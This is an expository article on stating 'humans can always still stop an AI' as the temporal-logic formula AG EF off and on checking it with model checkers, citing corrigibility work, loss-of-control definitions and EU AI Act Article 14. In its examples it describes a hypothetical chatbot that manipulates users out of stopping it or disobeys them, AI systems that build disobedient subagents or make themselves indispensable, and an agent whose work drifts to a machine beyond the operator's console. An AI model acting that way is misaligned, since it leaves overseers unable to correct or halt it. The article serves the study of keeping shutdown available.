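# Proving that humans can always still intervene: shutdown and override as branching-time temporal logic properties

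## What does it mean that humans can still intervene?

Branching-time temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system could behave when it has more than one possible next step. Computer scientists developed it around 1980 to check hardware and software designs. In this kind of checking, called model checking, a program takes a finite mathematical model of a design and a requirement written as a formula, and decides whether the model meets the requirement. Many requirements concern what must or must never happen, but others concern what can still happen, such as the AI safety requirement that people can always still stop or override an AI system. This requirement is usually written AG EF off, where A means "on every path" and E means "on some path". It means that from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to an intervention state, which is a state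 in which a human stop or override has taken effect. The label "off" marks intervention states in formulas.

### Available, obeyed, used

People may mean any of three things by "we can still stop it", and the formula AG EF off expresses only the first. The first is that a stop is available, meaning that from every state the system can reach, there is some course of events in which a human stop takes effect. The second is that the system obeys, so that it stops when people tell it to and does not influence them beforehand to keep them from asking. The third is that people will use the stop, which requires someone to notice the trouble, decide to act, and do so.

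An example from Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, helps distinguish these. They imagine a future, highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might shape the conversation so that the user never wants to leave and so never uses the stop. It might also disobey the user by opening a new window after being told to go away. In either case, a stop is available throughout if the computer has a working power switch within the user's reach.

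Corrigibility is the technical name for the obedience claim. A corrigible AI system accepts people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, and does not resist, deceive or manipulate them to prevent it. The informal definition that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015 also requires the system to preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. That requirement is close to availability, but it concerns only the agent's behavior, while availability depends on the agent and its surroundings together. Shutdown can be available, for example, because of a circuit breaker in a locked room that the agent cannot touch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) draws a similar distinction, focusing on whether agents tolerate being turned off and leaving out the preservation of safety measures. Whether present-day agents tolerate shutdown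 is a question for experiments, and Thorstad finds the existing ones too narrow to support predictions about catastrophes.

Carey and Everitt give the distinction a mathematical form. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 that the system and any subagents have shut down. Obedience is then

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

which means that if somebody makes the request, shutdown follows with certainty. Their second condition, vigilance, concerns the human: she requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the system carry on is worse in expectation than stopping it. A third condition, caution, closes a loophole. A system could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never switch it off, so they also require that shutting it down leaves her, in expectation, no worse off than a neutral baseline.

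Together, the three conditions imply that the system does the human no harm on average. Where carrying on would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the system to stop, and the obedient system does. Everywhere else, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. So the average outcome is at least as good as that of shutting down every time, which caution guarantees is no worse than the baseline. Without vigilance the proof fails, however obedient the system is.

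Obedience and the availability of shutdown can each fail without the other. Carey and Everitt separate the system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, because a system that has created disobedient subagents may decide to obey and still be unable to shut down. They also allow for a human who pulls the plug whatever the system decides. The formula AG EF off doesn't represent decisions or probabilities. It requires only that a stop always remain possible, however unlikely.

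### Why availability matters

The other two conditions are worthless without availability. Once a system enters a state from which no path leads to a stop, neither a change in the system's disposition nor a more alert operator can help. Official definitions of the worst outcomes describe a very similar state.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI published in February, defines loss of control as scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It treats these scenarios as hypothetical and notes that experts disagree widely about them, with some calling them implausible and others giving credence to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, still uses an older phrase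 that the report's definition does not, "no clear path to regaining control". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the existing definitions and found that some focus on the loss of reliable direction or oversight and others on the lack of a way to regain control.

The word "impossible" in the report's definition translates almost directly into the formula AG EF off. If the formula is false of an accurate model, the system can reach a state from which no continuation contains a human stop. In that state, control is permanently lost, at least in the narrow sense of being able to stop the system. The formula can't express "extremely costly", because it treats a stop that takes one keystroke the same as a stop that requires cutting the power to a city. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to such incidents, calls the line between costly and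 impossible the critical distinction and bases its taxonomy on it. A proof of AG EF off would show that a stop always remains possible, but not how costly it would be. The formula also doesn't capture the "clear" in "no clear path", since a path to a stop may exist without anyone knowing what it is.

Keeping intervention available does not prevent every kind of loss of control. The *Singapore Consensus* includes scenarios in which people passively cede control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions these scenarios, describing a society that relies so heavily on AI for its decisions that human control withers, though its section on loss of control deals with systems that actively undermine control. In the passive case, the off switch may still work perfectly, but people don't use it.

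Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes the availability of human intervention a design requirement for high-risk AI systems. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it come to a halt "in a safe state". A self-driving car that halts in the fast lane is off but not safe, so a designer who wanted to prove compliance would need a label that means "safely halted" rather than just "off". The same paragraph also addresses use, requiring that overseers be in a position to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It has no separate provision for a system that resists being stopped.

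The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, applies it from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the first group includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and the second includes AI in medical devices, toys and lifts. A system on the market before its date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

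### A proof, relative to a model

Article 14 calls for design measures but does not mention proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for proofs because tests can reveal failures in an AI system but cannot rule out the ones that testers miss. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. The paper proposes that a verifier prove that the system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, or failing that, bound the probability of a violation. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world around it, and the specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. Because the result depends on the world model, the paper wants the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. AG EF off could serve as the specification, and it is simpler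 to define than the paper's leading example, that the system never takes an action that may plausibly harm a human. That example needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and the paper concedes that neither is easy to supply. "Off" needs only a way to recognise that a human stop has taken effect, though this is still not trivial if the system can leave copies of itself running elsewhere.

### States, steps and paths

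For a formula like AG EF off, the world model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, the steps allowed between them, and labels that record what is true in each state. For example, suppose a woman lives alone in a flat whose front door locks itself when it closes. Three states are enough to describe her situation: Home, Out with key, and Out without key. A state is a snapshot of everything the model tracks, which here excludes the weather and the time of day. The label "in" is true at Home and false in the other two states.

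| From | Allowed steps |
|---|---|
| Home | stay at Home; go to Out with key; go to Out without key |
| Out with key | stay there; go Home; go to Out without key |
| Out without key | stay there |

Three steps lead out of home, and the model does not specify which one the woman takes or how likely each is. This is called nondeterminism. Modellers use it for whatever they cannot predict or prefer not to assume, which here is the woman's memory. In a model of an AI system, it would cover things like the agent's choices, the operator's choices and faults in the network between them.

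A path is an endless sequence of states in which each state leads to the next by an allowed step. On one path, she goes out with her key every morning and comes home every night, forever. On another, she goes out with her key and never returns. A state is reachable if some path from the starting state includes it. All three states are reachable if she starts at Home.

She can't always still get in, because forgetting her key once puts her in Out without key, and no path leads from there to Home. She could fix this by wearing the key on a chain round her neck, which removes both steps into Out without key. The state stays in the model, but a claim about every state she can reach may ignore it, because she can no longer reach it. Alternatively, she could leave a spare key with a neighbour, which adds a step from Out without key to Home. AG EF off is the same property for an AI system, with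 "off" in place of "in".

### Never, eventually and can

Computer scientists classify requirements by how they can be violated. A safety property says that something bad never happens, such as "she is never out without her key". If it fails, it fails at a definite moment, and a record up to that moment proves the failure. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, such as "she eventually gets home". No finite record can refute it, since she might still get home tomorrow. "She can always still get in" is neither a safety nor a liveness property but a possibility property, which says that something can happen.

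In the example of the flat with the spare key next door, the possibility property holds because the resident can always still get in. The safety property fails because she can find herself outside without her key, and the liveness property fails because the model contains a path on which she stays out for ever.

A record of past behaviour also cannot establish a possibility property, because it traces a single path and the property depends on steps that could have been taken but were not. If the woman has never forgotten her key in thirty years, a diary of her comings and goings would be the same whether or not the neighbour has a spare. The operating logs of an AI system have the same limitation. Even if no shutdown has failed in years, one step off the path the system took there may be a state from which shutdown is impossible. Ruling this out requires a model that includes the untaken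 steps and a way to search it.

The word "safety" can mislead readers who move between the two literatures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use it for the most important requirements of any kind on an AI system's behaviour, rather than in the strict sense of formal methods. AG EF off can therefore be a safety specification in their sense without being a safety property in the formal-methods sense.

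People who want to be able to stop a system do not usually want a guarantee that they will stop it, so replacing "can" with "eventually" would be the wrong way to fix the weakness of "can". The resulting liveness property would require every run of the system to end sooner or later in a human stop. A system that works well and that nobody ever has reason to switch off would violate it.

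## How is "always still possible" written as a formula?

The claim that the woman in the flat can always still get in puts a claim about some path inside a claim about every path. Computation tree logic (CTL) is a language that allows this nesting. Clarke and Emerson introduced it in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (1982), a paper for a 1981 workshop. They built on an earlier branching-time logic by Ben-Ari, Manna and Pnueli. CTL adds an "until" operator to that logic, as Emerson and Halpern note in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time* (1985).

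Clarke and Emerson's *Using branching time temporal logic to synthesize synchronization skeletons* describes how to automatically generate the part of a concurrent program that coordinates its processes, which run at the same time. The designer writes a formula for how the processes should coordinate. A procedure then either builds a finite model that satisfies the formula or finds that the requirements are inconsistent. If it builds a model, the designer can read the coordinating code from it.

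### The operators

Most CTL operators are a pair of letters. The first is either A, for all paths that start in the present state, or E, for at least one of them. The second describes what happens along the path. X means "in the next state", F means "in some state, now or later", and G means "in every state from now on". The second letter can also be U, for "until", which takes two conditions and means that the second condition becomes true at some point and the first is true in every state before that.

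| Formula | True in a state when |
|---|---|
| EX φ | some step from the state leads to one where φ is true |
| EF φ | some path from the state contains a state where φ is true |
| AF φ | every path from the state contains a state where φ is true |
| AG φ | φ is true in every state on every path from the state |
| E(φ U ψ) | some path from the state reaches a state where ψ is true, and φ is true in every state before it |

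The Greek letters stand for any CTL formula, whether a single label such as "off" or a longer formula. A CTL formula is true or false in a state, not on a path, so any CTL formula can replace φ inside another.

Randour's lecture notes, *Formal Methods for System Design* (2021), define E(φ U ψ) as true in a state s when there is a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … with s₀ = s, and a number j ≥ 0, such that ψ is true in sⱼ and φ is true in sᵢ for every i < j. EF φ is short for E(true U φ), and AG φ is short for "not EF not φ". Because j can be 0, EF off is true in a state that is already off. Paths are infinite, so every state needs at least one step out of it. If a system can halt for good, the modeller gives its final state a step back to itself.

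AG EF off is easiest to read from the inside out:

- "off" is true in intervention states.
- "EF off" is true in any state from which some path leads to an intervention state.
- "AG EF off" is true in the starting state if EF off is true in every state on every path from there, which means in every reachable state.

The A refers to whatever path brought the system to its present state, while the E refers to a path that starts from that state and that the system may never follow.

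Formulas of this shape are common in courses on model checking. *Temporal Logic + CTL Model Checking* (Könighofer, 2024) gives an example in which two processes take turns with a shared resource. The formula AG EF, applied to their initial state, means that they can always get back to where they started. Könighofer's explanation begins "No matter where you are there is always a way". In an exercise from Masaryk University's *IA169 System Verification and Assurance*, students write a CTL formula for a system that always has an option to reset.

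### The console example

Suppose an AI agent works on a remote machine, and an operator can stop it from a console as long as the console is connected to that machine. Three states are enough for a first model. In Linked, the agent is working and the connection is up. In Unlinked, the agent is working and the connection is down. In Stopped, the operator's stop has taken effect. The system starts in Linked, and only Stopped is labeled "off".

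| From | Allowed steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | Linked | the agent carries on working |
| | Unlinked | the connection drops |
| | Stopped | the operator stops the agent |
| Unlinked | Unlinked | the connection stays down |
| | Linked | the connection comes back |
| Stopped | Stopped | the agent stays off |
| | Linked | the operator restarts the agent |

A variant of the model adds a fourth state, Stray, in which the work has moved to a machine that the console does not reach. Unlinked also has a step to Stray, and Stray's only step is to itself. The other states and steps are unchanged.

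To evaluate longer formulas, it helps to work out first where EX off, EF off and AF off are true.

| State | EX off | EF off | AF off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | true | true | false |
| Unlinked | false | true | false |
| Stopped | true | true | true |
| Stray (variant only) | false | false | false |

The first three rows are the same in both versions. EF off is true at Unlinked because the connection can come back and the operator can then stop the agent, which takes two steps. AF off is false at Unlinked because the connection might stay down forever, and it is also false at Linked because the agent might keep working forever without anyone stopping it.

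### Four similar formulas

We can put `AG` in front of each column's formula and keep `EF off` on its own for comparison, which gives four formulas to evaluate in the starting state.

| Formula | Without Stray | With Stray |
|---|---|---|
| EF off | true | true |
| AG EF off | true | false |
| AG AF off | false | false |
| AG EX off | false | false |

Of the four formulas, only AG EF off has different values in the two versions, so it is the only one a designer could use to detect the problem with Stray.

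A proof of EF off would give an operator very little assurance. The formula is true if she can stop the agent at some point on at least one path from the start. She can do that by pressing stop immediately, so the formula holds even if she would lose control an hour later.

With a proof of AG EF off, she would know that stopping the system never becomes permanently impossible. Her console might still be dead for the moment, leaving her unable to do anything. The proof would show that the connection can come back, but not that it will.

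AG AF off has the same drawback as requiring every run to end in a stop, but to a greater degree. Randour proves that a formula of this form is true exactly when every path visits the labelled states infinitely often, so the operator would have to stop the agent infinitely many times.

AG EX off would be useful because it would mean that the stop could always be reached in one step. It fails because no step leads from Unlinked to Stopped. The designer could fix this by adding a stop that does not depend on the connection, such as a technician beside the machine who can cut its power. In the variant, Stray would also need such a stop. How much time one step represents depends on the model.

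AG EX off implies AG EF off, because a single step is the beginning of a path. AG AF off also implies AG EF off, because every state has at least one path out of it, so if all paths from a state reach a stop, at least one does. AG EF off implies EF off, because the starting state is reachable. None of these implications works in reverse. In the version without Stray, AG EF off is true but both stronger formulas are false. In the version with Stray, EF off is true but AG EF off is false.

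None of the four formulas restricts the path to the stop, but the operator U can. Suppose a second label, "linked", marks the state Linked. Then E(linked U off) means that some path reaches a stop without the connection dropping first. This is true at Linked but false at Unlinked, because the connection is already down there.

### What failure looks like

Two equivalences are enough to work out what it means for AG EF off to be false. "Not AG φ" is the same as "EF not φ", because if φ is not true in every reachable state, some path leads to a state where it is false. "Not EF φ" is the same as "AG not φ", because if no path leads to φ, then φ is false in every state on every path. Applying them in turn gives

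not AG EF off = EF not EF off = EF AG not-off.

The last formula means that some path leads to a state from which no path contains an off state. The states reachable from that state, including the state itself, form a trap, which is a set of states that no step leaves and that contains no off state. No step leaves the set because any state it leads to is also reachable. Conversely, if the system can reach a trap, then AG not-off is true in every state of the trap, so AG EF off is false at the start. AG EF off therefore fails exactly when the system can reach a trap. In the console example with Stray, the trap consists of Stray alone.

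AG EF off is false of the variant even if the agent never actually enters Stray.

The console example has one starting state, so exactly one of AG EF off and its negation is true. Randour points out that both can fail when a system has several starting states, because the system satisfies a formula only if the formula is true in all of them. If an agent could start in either Linked or Stray, AG EF off would fail because of Stray. Its negation would also fail if Linked had no path into Stray.

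When a formula is false, engineers want to see why. Könighofer explains in another lecture, *Model Checking for CTL*, that a counterexample to a formula of the form AG φ is a finite path from a starting state to one where φ is false. The path Linked, Unlinked, Stray is such a counterexample, with EF off as φ, but it is less convincing than most. If φ were "the connection is up", anyone could see that it was false by looking at the last state on the path. Nobody can see from Stray alone that EF off is false there, because its being false is a claim about every path out of Stray. A complete explanation would therefore also include the trap, so that an engineer could check that it contains no intervention state and that no step leads out of it.

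### An invariant with a computed label

An invariant is a condition on single states that is true in every reachable state. "She is never out without her key" is an invariant because it rules out one kind of state. AG EF off can be put in the same form. EF off is either true or false in each state, so a model checker can find the states where it is true and label them, say, "stoppable". Randour describes the usual checking method as turning each part of a formula into a label before moving on to the larger part that contains it. AG EF off then becomes AG stoppable, which means that every reachable state has the label. In the console example, Linked, Unlinked and Stopped have it and Stray does not.

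Whether a state is "off" depends only on that state, and an engineer could check it by inspecting the machine, but whether it is "stoppable" depends on which steps exist elsewhere in the model. If the connection could never come back after dropping, Unlinked would no longer be stoppable, even though the agent and the console would look the same in that state. So AG EF off is an invariant once somebody has computed the "stoppable" label, but computing it requires searching the possible futures of each state. The formula is still not a safety property, because a record of the system's behaviour does not include the computed labels.

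### Why a linear-time formula cannot express it

Many verification tools use linear temporal logic (LTL) instead of CTL. LTL has the operators X, F, G and U but neither A nor E. An LTL formula describes a single path, and a system satisfies the formula if every path from the start does. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, proved that no LTL formula is equivalent to EF off. Their proof needs only two states and also works for AG EF off.

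The two states are Working and Off. Working has a step to itself and a step to Off. Off has only a step to itself, and it is the only state labelled "off". AG EF off is true at Working because the system can step to Off at any time. If we delete the step from Working to Off, the only path from Working stays there for ever, so AG EF off is false at Working.

Suppose some LTL formula q were equivalent to AG EF off. The first system satisfies AG EF off, so q would be true on every path from Working in that system, including the path that stays in Working forever. That path is the only one from Working in the second system, so the second system would also satisfy q, and therefore AG EF off. But the second system does not satisfy AG EF off, so no such q exists.

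The argument works because deleting a step can only remove paths. If every path fits a description, the paths that remain after a deletion still fit it, so a system never loses an LTL property by losing steps. It can lose a possibility property that way, which matters when a real system lacks a step that its model has. The same thing happens in the console example if someone removes the stop button. Every remaining path from Linked was already possible with the button, since an operator was always free not to press it.

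The most natural way to translate AG EF off into LTL is to drop the A and the E, which gives GF off. This formula means that the system is off infinitely often. The console example without Stray satisfies AG EF off but not GF off, because the agent might work forever without interruption. According to Randour's notes, if dropping every A and E from a CTL formula does not produce an equivalent LTL formula, then no LTL formula is equivalent to it. AG EF off therefore has no equivalent in LTL.

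The problem has a well-known workaround for EF off alone. In *Temporal Logic*, Kim suggests checking the LTL formula G not-off and reversing the answer, because if not every path avoids off, some path reaches it.

The trick fails for AG EF off because it would need an LTL formula equivalent to the negation, EF AG not-off, and none exists. The two versions of the console example prove this. The negation is true in the version with Stray. Deleting the step from Unlinked to Stray only removes paths, so any equivalent LTL formula would still hold. But the negation becomes false, because the system can no longer reach the trap.

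A tool that accepts only LTL could check G stoppable if something else had already computed which states are labelled stoppable. LTL cannot express EF off, which holds in a state if the system could reach off from there.

LTL can also express some properties that CTL cannot. For example, the LTL formula FG linked means that on every path, the connection is up from some point onward, and Randour says that CTL cannot express formulas of this form. Emerson and Halpern defined a larger logic, CTL*, which includes both by letting designers combine path letters and temporal operators freely.

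### The case for branching time

Computer scientists were already arguing about the two views of time when Clarke and Emerson presented CTL. Lamport's *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'* (1980) grew out of a Stanford seminar around 1978 on temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli had recently brought to computer science. The title refers to the difference between AF off and EF off. On a single path, a system that is not "never off" is off at some time, so "sometime" and "not never" mean the same thing. When time branches, "sometime off" means AF off (every path reaches a stop), and "not never off" means EF off (some path reaches a stop). At Linked, EF off is true and AF off is false.

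Lamport concluded that branching time suited nondeterministic programs but that linear time was preferable for concurrent ones. Emerson and Halpern objected that he had compared only two logics, and that a richer branching-time logic could express everything his linear one could. But they agreed that linear time was generally adequate for checking an existing concurrent program, where the aim is usually to show that all its runs are correct.

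Their case for branching time concerned requirements that a program keep certain alternatives open. Their example was a process that waits for characters from a keyboard, in a program that should allow for both a user who types something and one who never types. The natural linear-time requirement is that on every path the process either waits forever or eventually tries to handle a character. A program in which a character always arrives would satisfy this requirement, even though the designer meant to allow both possibilities.

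A linear-time requirement for the console example would have the same weakness. A designer might require that on every path the agent either runs forever or is eventually off. Every system satisfies this requirement, even one with no stop button.

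## How does a model checker decide the formula?

A model checker can decide AG EF off by searching backwards from the intervention states, which are labeled "off". It starts with the set of these states, adds every state that has a step into the set, and repeats this until a round adds nothing. A state that is n steps from the nearest off state is added in round n, and a state with no path to an off state is never added. The finished set therefore contains exactly the states where EF off is true. The checker then searches forwards from the starting state to find all the reachable states. AG EF off is true if they are all in the set.

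*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives an algorithm of this kind for all of CTL. The algorithm labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there. Because it treats AG φ as "not EF not φ", it replaces the forward search with a second backward search, which starts from the states where EF off is false. Both versions give the same result for the starting state, but the second also gives the value of AG EF off in every other state.

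### A run on the console example

In the variant with Stray, the first backward search goes as follows.

| Round | Set | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stopped | it is the only state labeled "off" |
| 1 | Stopped, Linked | the operator can stop the agent from Linked |
| 2 | Stopped, Linked, Unlinked | the connection can come back |
| 3 | no change | Stray's only step leads to itself |

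The forward search starts at Linked, finds Unlinked and Stopped, and then reaches Stray from Unlinked. Stray is reachable but not in the set of states that satisfy EF off, so AG EF off is false, and the checker reports the path Linked, Unlinked, Stray.

The second backward search starts from Stray and adds Unlinked, then Linked, then Stopped. AG EF off is therefore false in all four states. It is false even at Stopped because the operator can restart the agent, which might then move to the machine her console does not reach.

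### The same algorithm as fixed points

The backward search solves an equation. EF off is true in a state if the state is off already or if some step leads to a state where EF off is true. So the set X of states where EF off is true satisfies

X = off ∪ Pre(X),

where "off" stands for the set of off states and Pre(X) is the set of states with a step into X. A set that satisfies an equation like this is a fixed point. There can be several. In the variant, the set Stopped, Linked, Unlinked is a fixed point, but so is the set of all four states, because Stray has a step into any set that contains Stray. The larger set would count Stray as stoppable only because Stray leads to itself. The correct answer is the least fixed point, which the search finds by starting small and adding only the states that it has to.

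AG works the other way round. AG φ is true in a state if φ is true there and every step leads to a state where AG φ is true. The empty set always satisfies the corresponding equation, so this time the correct answer is the greatest fixed point. The checker finds it by starting with all the states and removing those that fail. If μ stands for "least" and ν for "greatest", the whole formula is

AG EF off = νY. ((μX. off ∨ EX X) ∧ AX Y),

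where AX Y is true in a state if every step from it leads into Y. In the variant, the outer computation removes Stray, then Unlinked, then Linked, then Stopped, and ends with the empty set. The inner part does not mention Y, so the checker needs to compute it only once.

Both computations end if the model is finite. In the lecture slides *CTL Model Checking*, Patrizi derives this from the Knaster-Tarski theorem. The set only grows in one computation and only shrinks in the other, so in a model with n states each set stops changing within n rounds. Engineers use the same kind of backward search to build controllers that keep a stop reachable.

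### What a failure report must contain

A full failure report must give the path into the trap and prove that it is a trap. In *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples*, Rensink (2026) works out what evidence this requires. He calls a state "closed" if the evidence includes every step that leaves it, and "open" if there may be others.

One path to a state where "off" is true proves that EF off is true at the start of the path. All the states on the path can be open, since extra steps would not remove it. To prove that EF off is false in a state, the evidence must include every state the system could reach from there, all of them closed, because a missing step might lead to a state where "off" is true. For Stray, the evidence is one closed state where "off" is false and its step to itself. Linked and Unlinked can stay open, because they are needed only for the path to Stray.

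Shoham and Grumberg (2003), in *A Game-Based Framework for CTL Counterexamples and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement*, label each state in the report with a part of the formula that is false there. In the variant, an engineer would see AG EF off beside Linked and Unlinked, and EF off beside Stray. From these labels, she would know to stop following the path at Stray and start checking that nothing leads out of it.

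Neither kind of report takes much computation to produce. A checker can record Rensink's evidence while it labels the states, and Shoham and Grumberg's algorithm takes time proportional to the size of a graph that their checker has already built. Yet Shoham and Grumberg found that most tools returned only a path, or a path ending in a cycle. Clarke, Jha and colleagues made much the same complaint a year earlier in *Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking* (2002), and *Rich Counter-Examples* (2012) repeated it.

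An engineer can get the missing half by running such a tool again, starting from the last state of the reported path, to check AG not-off. If the formula holds, that state belongs to a trap.

Nobody can read a list of a million closed states, and Rensink concedes that his pictures help people only with small models. For a large trap, a short description such as "the work is on a machine that the console does not reach" is more useful. A program can check the description by confirming that no state that fits it is off and that every step from such a state leads to another state that fits it.

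### Why no single run proves success

A single run cannot prove AG EF off, even if it visits every state in the model. Without Stray, the formula is true, and the system can visit every state by repeating Linked, Unlinked, Linked, Stopped forever. The same run is possible in the version with Stray, where the formula is false.

A better proof of success gives each state a number, which is its distance in steps from the nearest stop. Without Stray, the numbers are 0 for Stopped, 1 for Linked and 2 for Unlinked. Anyone can then confirm the result without repeating the search, by checking that:

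- the starting state has a number, and every step from a numbered state leads to another numbered state;
- every state numbered 0 is off, and every other numbered state has a step to a state whose number is one lower.

Following the numbers brings the system closer to the target state with each step, but some steps, such as the connection coming back, may not be up to the operator.

### Running time and the number of states

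Clarke and colleagues proved that their algorithm's running time is at most proportional to the length of the formula times the total number of states and steps. Each operator takes one pass over the model, so doubling the model's size roughly doubles the time. A checker achieves this linear time by examining only the steps into states it has just added. The simple version in Patrizi's slides instead recomputes Pre of the whole set in every round, so the time for one operator can grow with the cube of the number of states.

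A linear-time check can still take too long when the number of states is enormous. A model of several components needs a state for every combination of their states, so each new component multiplies the total. Ten agents, each with its own three-state console, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

Suppose 30 yes-or-no variables describe a system and any one of them can change in a single step. The model has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states and about 32 billion steps. Recording which states are in the set takes one bit per state, or 128 mebibytes, but a checker that processes ten million steps a second needs about 54 minutes for one pass. With 40 variables, the record takes 128 gibibytes and one pass takes about 51 days. A checker can avoid some of this work by searching forwards first and ignoring states the system cannot reach.

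In 1986 Clarke, Emerson and Sistla recommended their method for models of up to a few thousand states. About ten years after the first model checkers, Clarke, Grumberg and Long reported in *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* a dramatic increase in the size of the systems that people could check. Much of this increase came from symbolic model checking, which describes a set of states with a formula over the variables instead of listing the states one by one, and computes Pre by transforming the formula. In the 30-variable system, for example, the seventh variable is true in over half a billion states, but the formula for that set is just the variable's name.

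Symbolic checkers often store these formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test the variables in a fixed order and merge identical parts. In 1990 Jerry Burch and colleagues used these diagrams to check systems with more than 10²⁰ states. The diagrams stay small only when the sets are regular enough, and for some sets they are enormous whatever the variable order. Computer scientists widely believe that no algorithm can be fast on every system, because even deciding EF off is PSPACE-complete when the system is described by its variables and the rules for changing them.

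### Which tools accept the formula

Some popular model checkers cannot take AG EF off as input, even though checking it on a finite model is easy in principle.

| Tool | Accepts AG EF off? | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| NuSMV and nuXmv | yes | `CTLSPEC AG EF off` |
| PRISM | yes, according to its syntax | `A [ G (E [ F "off" ]) ]` |
| UPPAAL, standard version | no | no equivalent query |
| UPPAAL TATL | yes | a query with empty player lists |
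| SPIN | no | an LTL formula, using Lamport's method below |
| TLC | no | a linear-time formula, using Lamport's method below |

PRISM is mainly a tool for probabilistic models, but it also has the operators A and E. According to PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics* page, a property can be any valid expression that includes these operators, so they can be nested. However, according to its *Property Specification* page, PRISM supports only "most of" CTL, so a designer could first test the nested query on the two versions of the console example. The answer should be true without Stray and false with it.

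UPPAAL checks models with real-valued clocks. It writes AG as `A[]` and EF as `E<>`, and UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries* allows only a plain condition on the state after either. In the forum thread *How to check a simple LTL formula in a TA*, Panahi (2024) reported a syntax error when trying to put `E<>` inside `A[]`. Marius Mikučionis replied that the tool does not support nested quantifiers, and suggested its "leads to" operator instead.

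The `-->` operator would be the wrong choice for shutdown. According to UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, `p --> q` means that whenever p is true, q eventually follows on every path. Setting p to "true" and q to "off" therefore gives AG AF off, not AG EF off.

The separate TATL version of UPPAAL handles games between several players and does allow nesting. Its operators express what a group of players can guarantee or cannot prevent. With no players listed, they reduce to A and E, according to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*. One example on that page checks whether, in every reachable state, two players can cooperate to reach a goal.

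### Proving the claim in linear time

SPIN accepts LTL, and TLC checks specifications in TLA+, a language based on Lamport's linear-time Temporal Logic of Actions. Neither logic has a formula that means "a stop is always possible" in every model. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) gives a method for proving the claim about a particular model, though Lamport considers such proofs useful mainly for checking that the model is sensible.

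The method adds assumptions that make the system stop again and again, and then proves that under those assumptions every path is off infinitely often. For the console example, two assumptions are enough:

- If the system is in Linked infinitely often, the operator stops the agent infinitely often.
- If the system is in Unlinked infinitely often, the connection comes back infinitely often.

Without Stray, every path visits at least one of the three states infinitely often. If that state is Stopped, there is nothing left to prove. If it is Linked, the first assumption implies infinitely many stops. If it is Unlinked, the second assumption implies that the system returns to Linked infinitely often, so the first assumption applies.

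These are fairness assumptions, meaning that if the system could take a certain step infinitely often, it does take it infinitely often. They only have to leave every finite beginning of a run with at least one continuation that satisfies them, a condition Lamport calls machine closure. They can be false of the real operator, who may never press stop. If machine closure holds, every reachable state has a path that satisfies the assumptions, and that path reaches a stop. The path also exists in the original model, so EF off is true in that state.

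With Stray, the proof fails, as it should. A path that ends in Stray visits Linked and Unlinked only finitely often, so it satisfies both assumptions, but it is not off infinitely often.

A careless designer could still get the wrong answer by replacing the second assumption with the similar-sounding "the system is in Linked or Stopped infinitely often". This excludes every path that enters Stray, so the check would succeed even in the variant. The new assumption breaks machine closure because the beginning Linked, Unlinked, Stray no longer has any allowed continuation. A designer can avoid this mistake by using only standard fairness conditions on steps that the model already has, since a theorem in Lamport's book *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) guarantees machine closure in that case.

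The method also works on models that no checker could search state by state. Lamport's example has two integers, x and y, both starting at 0. Each step changes x by one or, if x is 0, may change y by one instead. He proves that y = 17 is always possible by assuming that, from some point on, the system moves x towards 0 and then y towards 17. If y isn't 17 already, this takes |x| + |y − 17| steps. A backward search from y = 17 would never finish, because there are always new states further away.

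Lamport also proves that the method is complete in a limited sense. If "always possible" is true and the logic can express and prove the necessary facts about individual steps, then suitable assumptions exist. He constructs them by allowing only steps that reduce the distance to the goal by one. The same distances can be used to prove success in a finite model.

Lamport admits in the book that finding the assumptions by hand can be difficult. He thinks people are more likely to use the tool for a simpler check, testing whether the goal is false in every reachable state and hoping that it isn't. For shutdown, this would establish only EF off.

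### Models with infinitely many states

No algorithm can decide AG EF off for every program with unlimited memory. A deterministic program has only one path, so if its halted state is labelled "off", AG EF off is true exactly when the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether a program halts for every program.

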